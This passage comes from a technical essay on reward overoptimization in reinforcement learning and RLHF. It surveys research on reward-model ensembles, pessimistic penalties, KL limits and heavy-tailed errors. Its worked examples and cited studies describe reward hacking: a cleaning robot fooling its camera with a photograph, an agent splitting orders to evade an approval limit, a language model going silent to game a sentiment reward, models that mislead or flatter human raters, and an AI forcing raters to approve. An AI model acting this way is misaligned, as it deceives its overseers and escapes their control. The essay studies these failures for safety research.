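Afrin and Shihab's own guarantee has the same limit. Under their assumptions, the expected overestimate of the chosen option grows no faster than the square root of the logarithm of the number of options compared. But the bound is also proportional to the error that remains after averaging, which includes the error the evaluators share.

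### Early experiments on language models

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) reported encouraging results from the first systematic test of ensembles in RLHF. A large "gold" reward model labeled pairs of answers in place of human judges, and five smaller reward models learned from the labels. In another version, the researchers reversed 25% of the labels at random to imitate disagreement among human raters. The five models had the same pretrained network, data and training settings, and differed only in the random seed, which determined the starting values of the output layer and the order of the data.

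The researchers then optimized against the small models in two ways. The first was best-of-n sampling, in which a language model writes n answers and the one with the highest score is chosen. With n as high as 12,500, all the ensembles improved the final gold score by up to about 30% over a single reward model, and by up to about 75% when the labels were noisy. With noisy labels, however, simply averaging the scores eventually led to worse answers as n grew, while taking the minimum or penalizing variance did not.

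The second method was reinforcement learning, where the ensembles worked less well. The pessimistic rules reduced the decline in gold score but did not eliminate it. Adding a small penalty for drifting from the language model's original behavior eliminated it with little loss of performance. A single reward model needed a penalty twenty times as large, which noticeably reduced performance.

Coste and colleagues also tracked disagreement among the reward models during training with noisy labels. It grew by about 2.5 times when the language model trained on the average score, but by only about 20% when disagreement was penalized. Without the penalty, training evidently moved toward answers that some reward models overrated and others did not, which is a kind of error that an ensemble is well suited to detect.

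But the experiment couldn't show what happens when human raters consistently favor the wrong answers, an important source of shared error. The gold model both supplied the labels and defined true value, so the labels were correct apart from random mistakes.

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained reward models on human preference data. They pretrained five networks from scratch with different random seeds, then fine-tuned each one five times with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models for each task and network size. They built some ensembles from five models with different pretraining and others from five models that differed only in fine-tuning.

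All 25 reward models were about equally accurate on data like their training data, but their scores diverged on answers that one of them had selected. In a test on summaries of Reddit posts, each model in turn picked the summary it scored highest out of 64. The largest models gave their own picks an average score of 2.88. Models with the same pretraining gave those picks 2.63, and models with different pretraining gave them 2.35. Scores from models with the same pretraining therefore revealed less than half as much overrating as scores from models with different pretraining.

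The same pattern appeared when the ensembles did the selecting. A larger reward model compared each chosen summary with one from the original language model:

| Evaluator that picked the best of 64 summaries | How often its pick won |
|---|---|
| Single reward model | 85.3% |
| Five models, different fine-tuning only | 87.3% |
| Five models, different pretraining | 90.0% |

These ensembles averaged their evaluators' scores. When the evaluators had different pretraining, subtracting the standard deviation from the average gave 89.5% and taking the minimum gave 88.3%. Pessimism slightly beat averaging, but only with smaller models. At least in this test, diversity among the evaluators therefore mattered more than the rule for combining their scores.

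### Failures that every ensemble missed

Eisenstein and colleagues then looked at what the language models had learned from the most diverse ensembles. After training, a model trained to be helpful wrote about half of its answers as lists, although lists made up only about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the human preference data. A model trained to summarize wrote summaries twice as long as before and copied longer passages from the original. One trained for factual accuracy wrote short summaries that left out numbers, presumably because a summary that states less is less likely to contradict its source.

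Human raters had slightly preferred longer summaries, and training greatly exaggerated that preference. All five reward models had learned this preference, so they did not disagree about the long summaries. The researchers say the ensemble failed because members of an ensemble tend to disagree about close cases near their training data, but can all extend the same pattern in the same direction far from those data.

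These tests used the average score, so they don't directly show that using the minimum would have failed. The minimum might have reduced the use of lists, since only three of the five reward models, when used alone, led to lists at the same rate as the ensemble. It probably would have done little about length, since training on each of the five alone also produced much longer summaries.

### Audits of real evaluators in 2026

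Afrin and Shihab measured correlated errors in publicly available reward models. They tested five models from three families, using a separate, stronger one as a stand-in for true quality. On answers from each of two small language models, four evaluators drawn from all three families were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones. Using four evaluators instead of one reduced the overrating of the highest-rated of 32 answers from 1.19 to 0.80 for the first language model and from 1.27 to 0.69 for the second. That answer's shortfall from the best available one shrank less, from 1.80 to 1.62 for the first and from 1.72 to 1.45 for the second.

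The figure of 1.5 depends on the stand-in. The stand-in's random errors look like an error that all the evaluators share and make the effective number too low. If the stand-in makes some of the same mistakes as the evaluators, they cancel out of the comparison and make the number too high. Still, the result agrees with a larger study that Afrin and Shihab cite, in which Guneet Kohli found that nine leading models from seven families provided only about two independent votes.

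A second audit avoided the stand-in by using school mathematics problems, whose answers a program can check. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each of 120 test problems, and at least one was correct for 44 of the problems. The results for several ways of choosing among the answers were as follows:

| Rule | Problems with a correct answer chosen |
|---|---|
| Best single evaluator | 9 |
| Mean of five | 12 |
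| Minimum of five | 13 |
| Mean minus a penalty for disagreement | 13 |

The minimum beat the mean by one problem, which is well within chance. None of the other rules clearly beat the mean either, including one built to correct for hidden shared influences. Across all the combinations tested, five evaluators did better than one by about 3 percentage points and overrated their choices less. But every rule chose a wrong answer for most of the problems that had a right one available. Some of this failure may be due to weak evaluators rather than shared error. The language model also got only about 3% of its answers right, so the audit provides little evidence about stronger systems.

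Fu and Xue (2026), in *UMM-RM*, tested ensembles of four reward models as a baseline for their own method. On a set of human judgments about helpfulness, a single reward model agreed with people 44.6% of the time. The mean, the minimum and the variance penalty agreed with them between 54.6% and 55.0% of the time. The gain came from having several models, and the choice among the three rules made almost no difference. (Guessing would score 50%, so none of these evaluators was good.)

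Other evidence suggests that disagreement among evaluators is a weak guide to where they are wrong. In a 2022 study, Adam Gleave and Geoffrey Irving found that an ensemble's uncertainty was only weakly related to its error. They suspected that the members were too similar because they all came from one pretrained model. Afrin and Shihab tried collecting extra training data where evaluators disagreed most. Over three training runs, the average benefit was too small to distinguish from chance.

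### When one accurate evaluator is enough

Taking the lowest score can work even when most evaluators are wrong. Coste and colleagues justify it because the minimum won't overrate an option as long as at least one evaluator doesn't. That evaluator can be a different one each time, so one could catch the overlong answers and another the false ones.

If five evaluators have independent errors that are equally likely to be high or low, all five overrate a given option about 3% of the time. If their errors are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.5, this happens about 17% of the time. Adding evaluators makes it rarer, but partly by lowering the minimum score for every option. If the individual errors are equally noisy for every option, taking the minimum lowers all the scores by the same amount on average, and the shared error still affects the ranking. To change the agent's choice, some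 evaluator has to give a low score specifically to the option that the others overrate.

The strongest use of this idea is Cohen's proposal, in *Safety cases for Pessimism*, for eliciting an AI system's knowledge. It addresses a problem that Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu posed in 2021, in which an AI system guards a diamond and understands events that the people watching the camera do not. Using videos that people have labeled "there" or "gone", the system's designers train a reporter, a second model that reads the first one's internal state and reports whether the diamond is still there.

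Two kinds of reporter could fit these labels. A direct translator reports what the AI system believes about the diamond. A human simulator predicts what a person would say after watching the video. They agree on every case that people judged correctly, but if a thief fools the camera, the translator reports that the diamond is gone and the simulator reports that it is there.

Researchers usually consider a training method a failure if it could produce a human simulator. Cohen suggests training many reporters and raising the alarm if any of them says the diamond is gone. Human simulators then do no harm as long as at least one reporter is a direct translator. This standard is much easier to meet, since the designers don't have to know which reporter is the translator.

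A translator can report a theft only if the AI system itself represents it. The translator must also match the labels closely enough to be kept after training. Suppose 10 of 1,000 labeled videos show thefts that fooled the labelers. A perfect translator then disagrees with 1% of the labels, while a perfect human simulator matches them all. If the designers keep only reporters with an error rate below 0.5%, they discard the translator.

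Training may also fail to produce the translator, even if the translator fits the data perfectly. If each training run has an independent 1% chance of producing one, 100 runs include at least one translator 63% of the time, and 459 runs do so 99% of the time. If training always produces human simulators, more runs don't help. In the 2023 experiments, models that differed only in their fine-tuning seed shared many errors, which gives some reason to worry that reporters from one pretrained network might all be human simulators.

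Cohen offers an alternative that doesn't depend on luck in training. The designers train a single reporter and penalize it slightly each time it says the diamond is there. The reporter must still match the labels, but where they allow either answer, the penalty pushes it toward saying the diamond is gone. Cohen's suggestion to make unwanted models more complicated applies here to human simulators.

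Both versions can produce false alarms. If 100 reporters each have an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, at least one will raise an alarm in 63% of safe cases. The designers could require several reporters to agree before acting, but then one translator would no longer be enough to trigger action. Pessimism therefore works best here if someone can easily investigate an alarm, for example by opening the vault.

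### Checks from outside the ensemble

If every reporter is a human simulator, they can all miss a theft and give the same reports as they would if the diamond were safe. People can detect these misses only by checking some of the cases in which no alarm sounded. If they inspect 300 such cases at random and find the diamond every time, they can be 95% confident that it is missing in fewer than 1% of cases without an alarm. This holds only while later cases resemble the earlier ones. A thief who has learned what the reporters overlook could avoid setting off the alarm in every later theft.

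For options that people can't inspect directly, Afrin and Shihab propose comparing the ensemble with two outside judges. Two are needed because a single judge's errors would look like errors shared by the ensemble. Subtracting each judge's rating from the ensemble's score gives two differences, each containing the ensemble's error and one judge's error. If the judges' errors are independent of each other and of the ensemble's, the covariance of the two differences equals the variance of the ensemble's error, including the part its members share.

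In a simulation where the correct variance was 0.625, the estimate from a single noisy judge rose as high as 1.63, while the estimate from two judges stayed between 0.621 and 0.623. Suitable pairs of real judges are harder to find. Afrin and Shihab compared the ratings of two reward models from different families and found a rank correlation of 0.42 on mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended questions. At least one of the models must have been a poor guide to quality on the open-ended questions, but it was impossible to tell which from the ratings alone.

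Even with a program to check the answers, the method needed far more data than the 80 pairs of answers available for estimating the variance. Every calculated guarantee was too loose to rule anything out, and useful guarantees would take an estimated 100,000 pairs.

An outside judge's independence matters as well as its strength. Eisenstein's team first evaluated their language models with a larger reward model trained on the same human preferences as the ensemble. When they used a second evaluator that was not trained on those preferences, they found more cases in which further training made the answers worse. Fu and Xue's reference model was also trained on the same preference data as the reward models it was meant to check, so it may have missed errors that came from those data.

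An estimate of the shared error, like calibration, describes an average, so someone still has to check the options the agent selects before it acts on them. The only conclusive check of an untried plan may be to carry it out.

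## Errors among options that look well understood

A pessimistic agent is cautious about options it knows little about. This protects people only if harmful errors lie where the agent is uncertain (premise 1). *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) makes the usual case for this premise, arguing that agents over-optimize where uncertainty about the reward is highest. Its method discounts rewards in proportion to that uncertainty, which reduced reward hacking (earning high scores without doing what people wanted) by 93.6% in simple grid worlds. A reduction that large suggests that most of the exploits in those worlds lay where the agent was uncertain.

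*Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (2024) describes similarly favorable conditions for language models, in which the data cover nearly optimal answers much better than poor ones. A penalty on answers with little data then falls mainly on the poor answers.

The pessimism penalty doesn't help with options that seem well covered by the agent's training data, because the agent's estimated uncertainty about them is low whether or not its evaluator is accurate. A bad option can seem well covered because the agent's features don't distinguish it from good ones, people labeled it wrongly, or it consists of familiar steps.

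### How a small average error permits a large loss

Developers usually test an evaluator by its average error on data like its training data. But an agent that optimizes doesn't choose options in the proportions found in that data. Suppose a reward model scores answers from 0 to 1. It scores 999 of every 1,000 recorded answers correctly and gives the other one a 1 when it deserves a 0. Its average error on the recorded answers is 0.001. If the agent learns to give only answers of the overrated kind, the reward model's average error on the agent's answers is 1.

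Jiang and Xie's coverage ratio C, which compares a policy's choices with the data, limits the damage:

average error on the agent's choices ≤ C × average error on the data

In the example, C is 1,000, so the limit is 1. Together with the earlier bound on a plain maximizer's loss, this gives

loss ≤ (C of the chosen policy + C of the best policy) × average error on the data

If both ratios are at most 10 and the average error is 0.001, the loss is at most 0.02. The danger therefore disappears if the evaluator is accurate enough even on the rarest options the agent can choose, or if something keeps the agent's choices close to the data. A participant in *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, a dialogue on the forum LessWrong, also argues informally that an approximate reward model is harmless as long as it is approximately right everywhere.

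*Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) gives guarantees of this type for plain maximizers and pessimists, but the pessimist's guarantee is harder to use. If none of the reward functions the pessimist considers is exactly right, the pessimist needs an upper limit on the resulting error before it starts, and a limit that is certain to hold may be too crude to be useful.

A penalty for thin data may not catch the overrated answers in the example, since a thousand of the million records would be of that kind. If the noise in each rating has a standard deviation of 1, the standard error for those answers is about 0.03, so subtracting two standard errors reduces an overestimate of 1 by only about 0.06. An evaluator with a thousand accurate ratings of one kind of answer should normally learn its value. It can still misjudge that kind if it can't distinguish it from others or if the ratings are wrong.

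### Features that miss the difference

To decide whether an option is familiar, an agent needs a way of comparing it with its data. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* makes the comparison with the reward model's own features, which are the numbers the network computes from an answer before it gives a score. If h is the list of features for a new answer, the distance from familiar answers is

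√((h − v)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − v))

where v is a reference point among the familiar answers and Σ records how their features vary. A deviation counts for more in a direction in which familiar answers hardly vary. Training then penalizes answers that lie far away.

Two options with the same features get the same score and the same penalty. Suppose a cleaning robot judges its work by a camera image and has a record of 10,000 images of clean rooms. It can clean the room or hang a photograph of a clean room in front of the camera.

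| | Clean the room | Hang the photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated value of the result | 10 | 10 |
| Uncertainty penalty | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Cost of the effort | 3 | 1 |
| Pessimistic score | 6.9 | 8.9 |
| True value | 7 | −1 |

The robot hangs the photograph. It may never have hung one before, but it measures familiarity only from the image, and this kind of image is very familiar. Making the robot more pessimistic lowers both scores by the same amount, so its choice stays the same. Adding more evaluators that use the same features doesn't help either, because they share the error.

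The LessWrong dialogue describes a larger version of this. An AI system trained on human ratings might learn to seek whatever a person would approve of after seeing snapshots from certain places and times. It would then put great effort into making those snapshots look good, and its goal would not limit what it did to the rest of the world.

Learned features are prone to this because training rewards a network for predicting its data, not for preserving every distinction that might matter later. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) gives the example of a network that learns to recognize insects from photographs taken in nature. It may rely on the foliage behind them and fail when an insect appears on an unusual background. Such a network could also mistake a bare leaf for a typical insect picture. Maier and colleagues argue that these mistakes will persist as models and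 datasets grow, because far more functions fit any finite sample than are correct.

Finer features would distinguish the photograph from the room, but they also make ordinary situations look new. Thirty yes-or-no details have more than a billion combinations, so 10,000 records cover fewer than one in 100,000 of them. A robot that treated every detail as relevant would be unsure about almost every room it entered. It has to ignore most details to act at all, and the exploit may depend on one of them.

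### Plentiful data with wrong labels

Even perfect features don't help if the labels contain systematic errors. The LessWrong dialogue begins with Yudkowsky's claim that human raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors". If he is right, an evaluator that gets better at predicting ratings also gets better at predicting these errors.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) found that training a language model on human feedback made people approve of its outputs more often but barely made the outputs more correct. Approval rose by 9.4% or 6.0% on question answering, depending on the reward model, and by 14.3% on programming. People also accepted wrong outputs more often than before, and on question answering they more often did so with complete confidence.

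*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) examined preference data for phrases that express certainty or doubt and found that raters were biased against expressions of doubt. They did not seem to favor certainty, since phrases expressing it were slightly more common in the answers they rejected. The reward model was also biased against doubt. It gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, statements with added certainty 0.82 and statements with expressed doubt −1.86. A wrong answer that is plainly stated can therefore score higher than one that honestly expresses doubt.

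Raters also tend to favor answers that agree with the user, according to research that *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) summarizes. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out how training magnifies this preference. In their idealized model, training changes the probability of each answer in this way:

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(s × reward)

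where s is the strength of the optimization. Agreement with users' false beliefs becomes more common exactly when the agreeing answers have a higher average value of e^(s × reward) than the correcting ones. In the authors' experiments, such gaps were common and changed the models' behavior in every configuration they tried.

Suppose a model agrees with a user's false claim 20% of the time before training, and raters prefer the agreeing answer in 73% of comparisons. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the usual rule for turning comparisons into rewards, this gives agreement a reward advantage of 1. With s = 3, training raises the rate of agreement to 83%. Now suppose a pessimist treats correcting the user as its reference and credits agreement only with the lowest advantage within two error spreads:

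| Comparisons | Error spread | Lowest plausible advantage | Rate of agreement after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.504 | about 0 | 20% |
| 100 | 0.226 | 0.55 | 56% |
| 1,000 | 0.071 | 0.86 | 77% |
| 10,000 | 0.023 | 0.95 | 81% |
| Unlimited | 0 | 1 | 83% |

Pessimism cancels the bias completely with 20 comparisons but has almost no effect with 10,000. The raters' mistake is the same size in every row, but the agent grows more certain of it with more comparisons.

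Shapira and colleagues note that the effect is small if the original model almost never agrees with false claims. If the model in the example agreed only one time in a thousand, training would raise the rate to about 2%. They also derive the smallest correction to the reward that keeps agreement from increasing. It is a penalty on agreement itself, so someone has to identify the unwanted behavior before the penalty can be applied.

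An agent could instead count disagreement among raters as uncertainty, even when it knows exactly how often they disagree. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting* does something like this by combining uncertainty about preferences with uncertainty from limited data. In the example, 27% of the judgments go against the majority, which could justify a penalty that more data would not remove. But the penalty would shrink as the raters agreed more, and it would also apply to good answers that people disagree about.

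### Familiar steps in an unfamiliar plan

A plan can be dangerous even if the agent has correct labels for every step. Suppose a company lets a software agent place orders under $1,000 without approval. Its record contains 5,000 such orders, all acceptable. The agent now buys a $9,500 machine, which its managers would have refused, by splitting the parts across ten orders of $950. Each order resembles thousands of earlier ones, so it carries almost no penalty.

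This is consistent with Jin and colleagues' theorem for sequences of choices, in which the total penalty along a path limits the loss. The theorem assumes that the description of each situation includes everything that affects later rewards, which in the example would have to include how much the agent has recently ordered from the same supplier. With that figure included, the agent would detect well before the tenth order that its situation was unfamiliar.

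Leaving the figure out is an ordinary design mistake, but designers can't avoid all such mistakes by including everything. With 20 routine actions, there are about ten trillion possible ten-action sequences. An agent that compared whole sequences would find nearly all of them unfamiliar, including harmless ones.

Something similar happens when the harm comes from repetition. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained language models on clinical counseling and creative writing. The share of counseling replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%. One such reply is harmless, so a reward model that scores replies separately is unlikely to penalize it. In creative writing, almost every story came to contain the word "galactic", whatever the prompt.

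Giving the evaluator more of the history may not fix this. In another experiment, Baldo and colleagues let the counseling model write up to four replies in each conversation and showed the reward model the earlier ones. The reward still kept rising, but the score on MindEval, an outside counseling benchmark, rose and then fell.

### Staying close to a learned imitator

Instead of estimating how familiar each option is, designers can require the agent to behave much like a trusted person. The penalty for drifting from a language model's original behavior is a version of this. The usual measure of drift is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

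KL(agent ‖ imitator) = average of log(agent's probability / imitator's probability)

The average is over the agent's actions, and with natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The measure heavily penalizes actions that the imitator almost never takes. If the imitator would take an action with probability 1 in 1,000 and the agent is certain to take it, the penalty is about 6.9 nats.

The imitator is only a learned model of the person. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) point out in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that the agent and the person can both be close to the imitator while the agent is infinitely far from the person. Suppose an administrator would never delete the company's backups. An imitator trained on 1,000 days of the administrator's behavior might still give deletion a probability of 1 in 1,000. It is an excellent model of the administrator, since the divergence between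 them is only about 0.001 nats. But an agent allowed to diverge from the imitator by up to 10 nats can delete the backups.

Their main theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator that considers every computable model of the person and gives shorter programs more weight. For any model of the person, there is a variant that behaves identically until some event E and then pursues the agent's reward. Like the punishing model in the precedent theorem, the variant keeps its share of the weight until E happens. Because the imitator averages over its models, it must give the variant's behavior some probability. The variant therefore permits the agent to behave that way, whereas the punishing model restrains a pessimist.

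Using this permission takes at most about 0.7 nats for each extra bit needed to describe the variant, so a variant with 100 extra bits takes at most about 69 nats. The agent uses these nats only once, because after it switches, the imitator assigns increasing probability to the new behavior and each further step looks normal. An agent allowed 0.001 nats per action would have a total of 1,000 nats over a million actions, more than enough to switch.

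More observations of the person barely help, because they change the bound only by using up simple events that could serve as E. The complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity, as Cohen and colleagues prove. They compare this with self-driving cars, which keep encountering unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

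### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues looked for the same effect in a language model, Mixtral. Their agent played a teacher in a written conversation and earned reward according to how positive the student's replies sounded. Mixtral wrote the student's part and also served as the imitator. The researchers gave the agent a KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for a whole conversation of 256 tokens (words or parts of words).

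With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the sentiment classifier gave each empty reply a neutral score of 0.5. The first few silences used most of the agent's budget. After that, Mixtral assigned a high probability to further silence, so continuing used very little. The agent also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more replies. With 10 nats, it behaved the same way but less consistently.

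With a budget of 10 nats, the agent can always do something that the imitator would do in only about one in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing to a student who is trying to talk. If they are right, the agent stayed within 10 nats of Mixtral but moved further than that from the people Mixtral imitates. When another language model compared transcripts, it rated plain Mixtral above the 10-nat agent 85% of the time and above the 20-nat agent 89% of the time.

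The experiment was small, with three usable runs at each budget, and the failure it produced, silence, is rude but not catastrophic. It also didn't test the theory's claim that the agent's behavior is simple because "maximize reward" is a short instruction, since silence is simple for other reasons. But it shows that an agent can diverge from the imitator once to enter a pattern in which the imitator assigns high probability to every later step. The effect was no weaker in longer conversations with the same total budget, so a small average divergence per token is poor evidence of safety.

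Merely sampling from an imitator is much less risky. Cohen and Hutter argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that an advanced imitator of humans would very probably not take over the world, because no human has ever done so and an imitator that did would be imitating humans very poorly. This is compatible with optimizers being riskier, since an imitator that gives a bad action a probability of 1 in 22,000 will seldom take it, but an optimizer may seek it out.

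### A pessimistic imitator

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the average over models of the person with a minimum. The imitator keeps a set of the most credible models and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. Suppose three models remain:

| | File the report | Email it | Delete it | Ask for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 | – |
| Model 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | – |
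| Model 3 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | – |
| Average | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.07 | – |
| Minimum | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.3 |

Under the averaging imitator, an agent can still choose deletion if it accepts a penalty of about 2.7 nats. The pessimistic imitator gives each action the lowest probability that any model assigns it, so it rules out deletion, which two models give zero probability. These minimums add up to 0.7, and the imitator asks for help with the remaining probability of 0.3.

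If the set contains the correct model of the person, the minimum probability across the set is never higher than the person's true probability, so any agent within 10 nats of the pessimistic imitator is also within 10 nats of the person. The agent therefore can't do anything the person would never do. Because the models take the whole history into account, this guarantee covers plans as well as single steps, which makes it the best available answer to the problem of familiar steps.

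The guarantee again requires realizability, and the set must be large enough to keep the correct model with high probability. The agent may also ask for help often. In earlier work, Cohen, Hutter and Neel Nanda proved that the cubes of the probabilities of asking have a finite sum over all time. That would allow a probability of 1/√t at step t, or about 2,000 requests in the first million steps.

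Nobody knows how to compute this imitator efficiently, so Cohen and colleagues have no experiments with it. They suggest that an ensemble might approximate the set of models, but where a catastrophe is possible, they are reluctant to rely on one without a strong argument that it covers every relevant possibility. They also concede that keeping an agent close to human behavior could limit how far it surpasses people.

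### Whether better labels would help

One could reply that all these errors come from poor data. If designers included many examples of tampering and deception labeled as bad, the agent would have good evidence against them, and an accurate evaluator would reject them without a penalty.

This is a good way to fix wrong labels if the labelers can recognize what is wrong, but correcting the known mistakes may leave others. Baldo and colleagues found 20 bad habits that their counseling model had learned, such as asking several questions at once. They paired replies that showed these habits with better replies to the same prompts, and added about 15,000 of these pairs to the roughly 30,000 in the reward model's original training data. When they trained the counseling model with the new reward model, its quality again rose and then fell, and most of the bad habits were new. The usual test of accuracy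 on held-out data did not reveal the problem, since the two reward models scored almost the same, at 78.5% and 78.6%.

This was one experiment on one task, and the exploits were mostly stylistic. The added pairs may also have preserved some old errors, because the researchers chose the better replies partly for their high scores from the original reward model. A method that kept adding penalties during training did much better, finishing with a MindEval score of 3.84, compared with 3.39 for training on the original reward model alone. However, it can only penalize behavior that has already appeared, so it is acceptable for correcting a stock phrase but not for preventing a seizure of power.

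Labels on tampering are also consistent with more than one lesson the agent could learn. In the LessWrong dialogue, one participant expects training to penalize an agent for forcing its raters to press the approval button. The other replies that the agent may learn only that its actual raters, who are watching a simulation, disapprove of this behavior. An agent that learned this could still force those raters to approve when it acts outside the simulation.

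Pessimism helps here in a way that labels alone do not, because a pessimistic agent can act on the explanation that predicts punishment, as in Cohen's safety case for lying. But each mistake by the raters is evidence against that explanation, as in his keyboard example, so pessimism and careful labeling work better together than alone.

Better labels help less when the features don't capture the difference between a real scene and a fake one. Labeled examples can teach the network to detect a fake scene if the image shows some sign of it, such as the edge of the photograph, but if the real and fake scenes produce identical images, the robot needs another camera. *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback* (2026) states a related limit, that no way of choosing what to label can compensate for data that leave out a feature direction the best policy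 uses.

The reply is weakest when an unfamiliar plan is made up of familiar steps. The ten orders for machine parts were already labeled correctly, since each was acceptable by itself. Designers could label the split purchase as bad, but the agent would have to learn that evading an approval limit is bad in general. If it learned only not to place ten orders of $950, it could place nineteen of $500.

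## What happens as the agent searches harder

In the worked example, a pessimist that subtracted twice the spread usually kept to the familiar option, worth 10, and avoided a hundred unfamiliar options worth 5 each. Suppose the agent now finds 10,000 unfamiliar options of the same kind. The highest of 10,000 normal errors averages about 3.85 spreads, compared with 2.5 for a hundred, so the best-looking unfamiliar option has an estimate of about 20.4. Subtracting twice its spread of 4 leaves 12.4, while the familiar option still scores 8. The pessimist now takes an unfamiliar option in almost every draw. A pessimist that subtracts three times the spread (k = 3) does so in about 90% of draws, up from 2.5%.

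The failure occurs here because the penalty was large enough for a hundred options but is too small for 10,000. Premise 3 requires the penalty to remain large enough as the number of options grows. Understated uncertainty and shared error don't explain the failure, since the agent reports every spread correctly and the errors are independent.

### How fast the penalty has to grow

The chance that a normal error exceeds t spreads is roughly e^(−t²/2). Among K options, about K × e^(−t²/2) errors are that large, and this number falls to one when

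t = √(2 log K)

where log is the natural logarithm. The largest of K independent errors averages slightly less than this many spreads. Afrin and Shihab note that it approaches this figure as K grows, so a penalty that grew more slowly would eventually fail. In the example, the numbers are as follows:

| Unfamiliar options (K) | Best estimate | Its score with k = 2 | k needed to prefer the familiar option | √(2 log K) |
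|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 15.0 | 7.0 | 1.7 | 3.0 |
| 10,000 | 20.4 | 12.4 | 3.5 | 4.3 |
| 1 million | 24.5 | 16.5 | 4.8 | 5.3 |
| 1 billion | 29.3 | 21.3 | 6.4 | 6.4 |

With 10,000 options and k = 4.3, the pessimist takes an unfamiliar option in only about 4% of draws. Setting k to √(2 log K) keeps the familiar option ahead on average until there are about a billion unfamiliar ones. At that point k is about 6.4, and the familiar option and the best unfamiliar one both score about 3.6, because a larger k also lowers the familiar option's score. Making k one-third larger would keep the familiar option ahead on average for any number of options. The factor of 4/3 is the unfamiliar spread divided by the difference between the two spreads. More data on the familiar option would also help. With sixteen times as many trials, its spread would fall to 0.25 and its score at k = 6.4 would be 8.4,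 up from 3.6.

The formula √(2 log K) grows slowly with the number of options K, doubling from 3.7 to 7.4 as K goes from a thousand to a trillion. But the number of plans grows exponentially with their length. An agent that chooses among 20 actions at each of H steps has 20^H possible plans, so the formula gives about 7.7 for ten steps and 77 for a thousand. The second figure is probably much higher than necessary, since plans that share steps also share errors. Still, a value of k that is large enough for a system that makes short plans may be too small for one that makes long plans.

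The example also overstates the harm from searching, because it makes every unfamiliar option worth 5. If their true values varied around 5 with a standard deviation of 2, a wider search would find better options as well as larger errors. A plain maximizer's choice would be worth about 7.2 on average with 100 options, 8.4 with 10,000 and 10.4 with a billion. All of these are better than the familiar option, even though the agent would expect about 32 in the last case. Whether searching harder improves the choice depends on how common very large errors are.

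### Errors with heavy tails

Normally distributed errors are rarely very large. Suppose instead that the chance of an error greater than t is 1/t³. The largest error is then about 5 among 100 options, 22 among 10,000 and 100 among a million. To offset it, a penalty would have to grow with the cube root of the number of options. Statisticians call such a distribution heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of exceeding a value eventually shrinks more slowly than any exponential as the value grows.

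*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) models an agent that picks at random among options that score above some threshold. An option's score is its true value plus an independent error. If the errors have sufficiently heavier tails than the values, the average value of the agent's choice falls back to the average over all options as the threshold rises, because a very high score is then far more likely to come from an enormous error than from high value. If the errors have light enough tails and value has no upper limit, the average value of the choice instead grows without limit.

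Kwa and colleagues prove a similar result for the KL penalty, which limits how far a language model drifts from its original behavior. With heavy-tailed errors, a policy can get an arbitrarily high average reward while staying arbitrarily close to the original model, by occasionally producing answers whose rewards are far too high. Suppose the chance of an error above t is 1/t³. A policy that produces an error above 1,000 once in a hundred answers raises its average reward by at least about 10, with a KL divergence from the original model of about 0.15 nats. If it instead produces an error above a million once in 100,000 answers, it gains at least as much with a divergence of only 0.0003 nats. The theorem shows that such policies exist, but Kwa and colleagues don't claim that training would usually find them.

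The theorems don't cover uncertainty penalties, but heavy tails make those less reliable too. A multiple of the spread is a reasonable limit on normally distributed errors, but a heavy-tailed error can be hundreds of times the spread. An agent that estimated the spread from ordinary cases would have little warning of an error that large.

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models and mostly found light ones. The larger model's rewards were roughly normal for 16,000 short texts written by a language model, but harder to interpret for random strings of tokens. The researchers also searched for strings with very high rewards, using a method for attacking language models. Producing the best of these strings 1% of the time would have used 13.35 nats and raised the average reward by less than 0.03. This is moderately reassuring about those two models, although the search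 covered only a tiny part of more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible strings.

Light tails aren't enough, because the favorable theorems also assume that an option's error is independent of its value. Suppose the evaluator is exactly right about very good and very bad options but makes large, normally distributed errors about mediocre ones. Mediocre options will then get most of the highest scores, however high the agent sets its threshold. Kwa and colleagues suspect that this kind of dependence explains why hard optimization has made language models worse, even though the reward models the team tested appear to have light tails.

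Designers can remove heavy tails by limiting the score to a fixed range, but this can introduce a new error. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent. If its designers cap its rewards and losses, it has no reason to distinguish a large loss from a ruinous one.

### Best-of-N sampling with a mostly accurate evaluator

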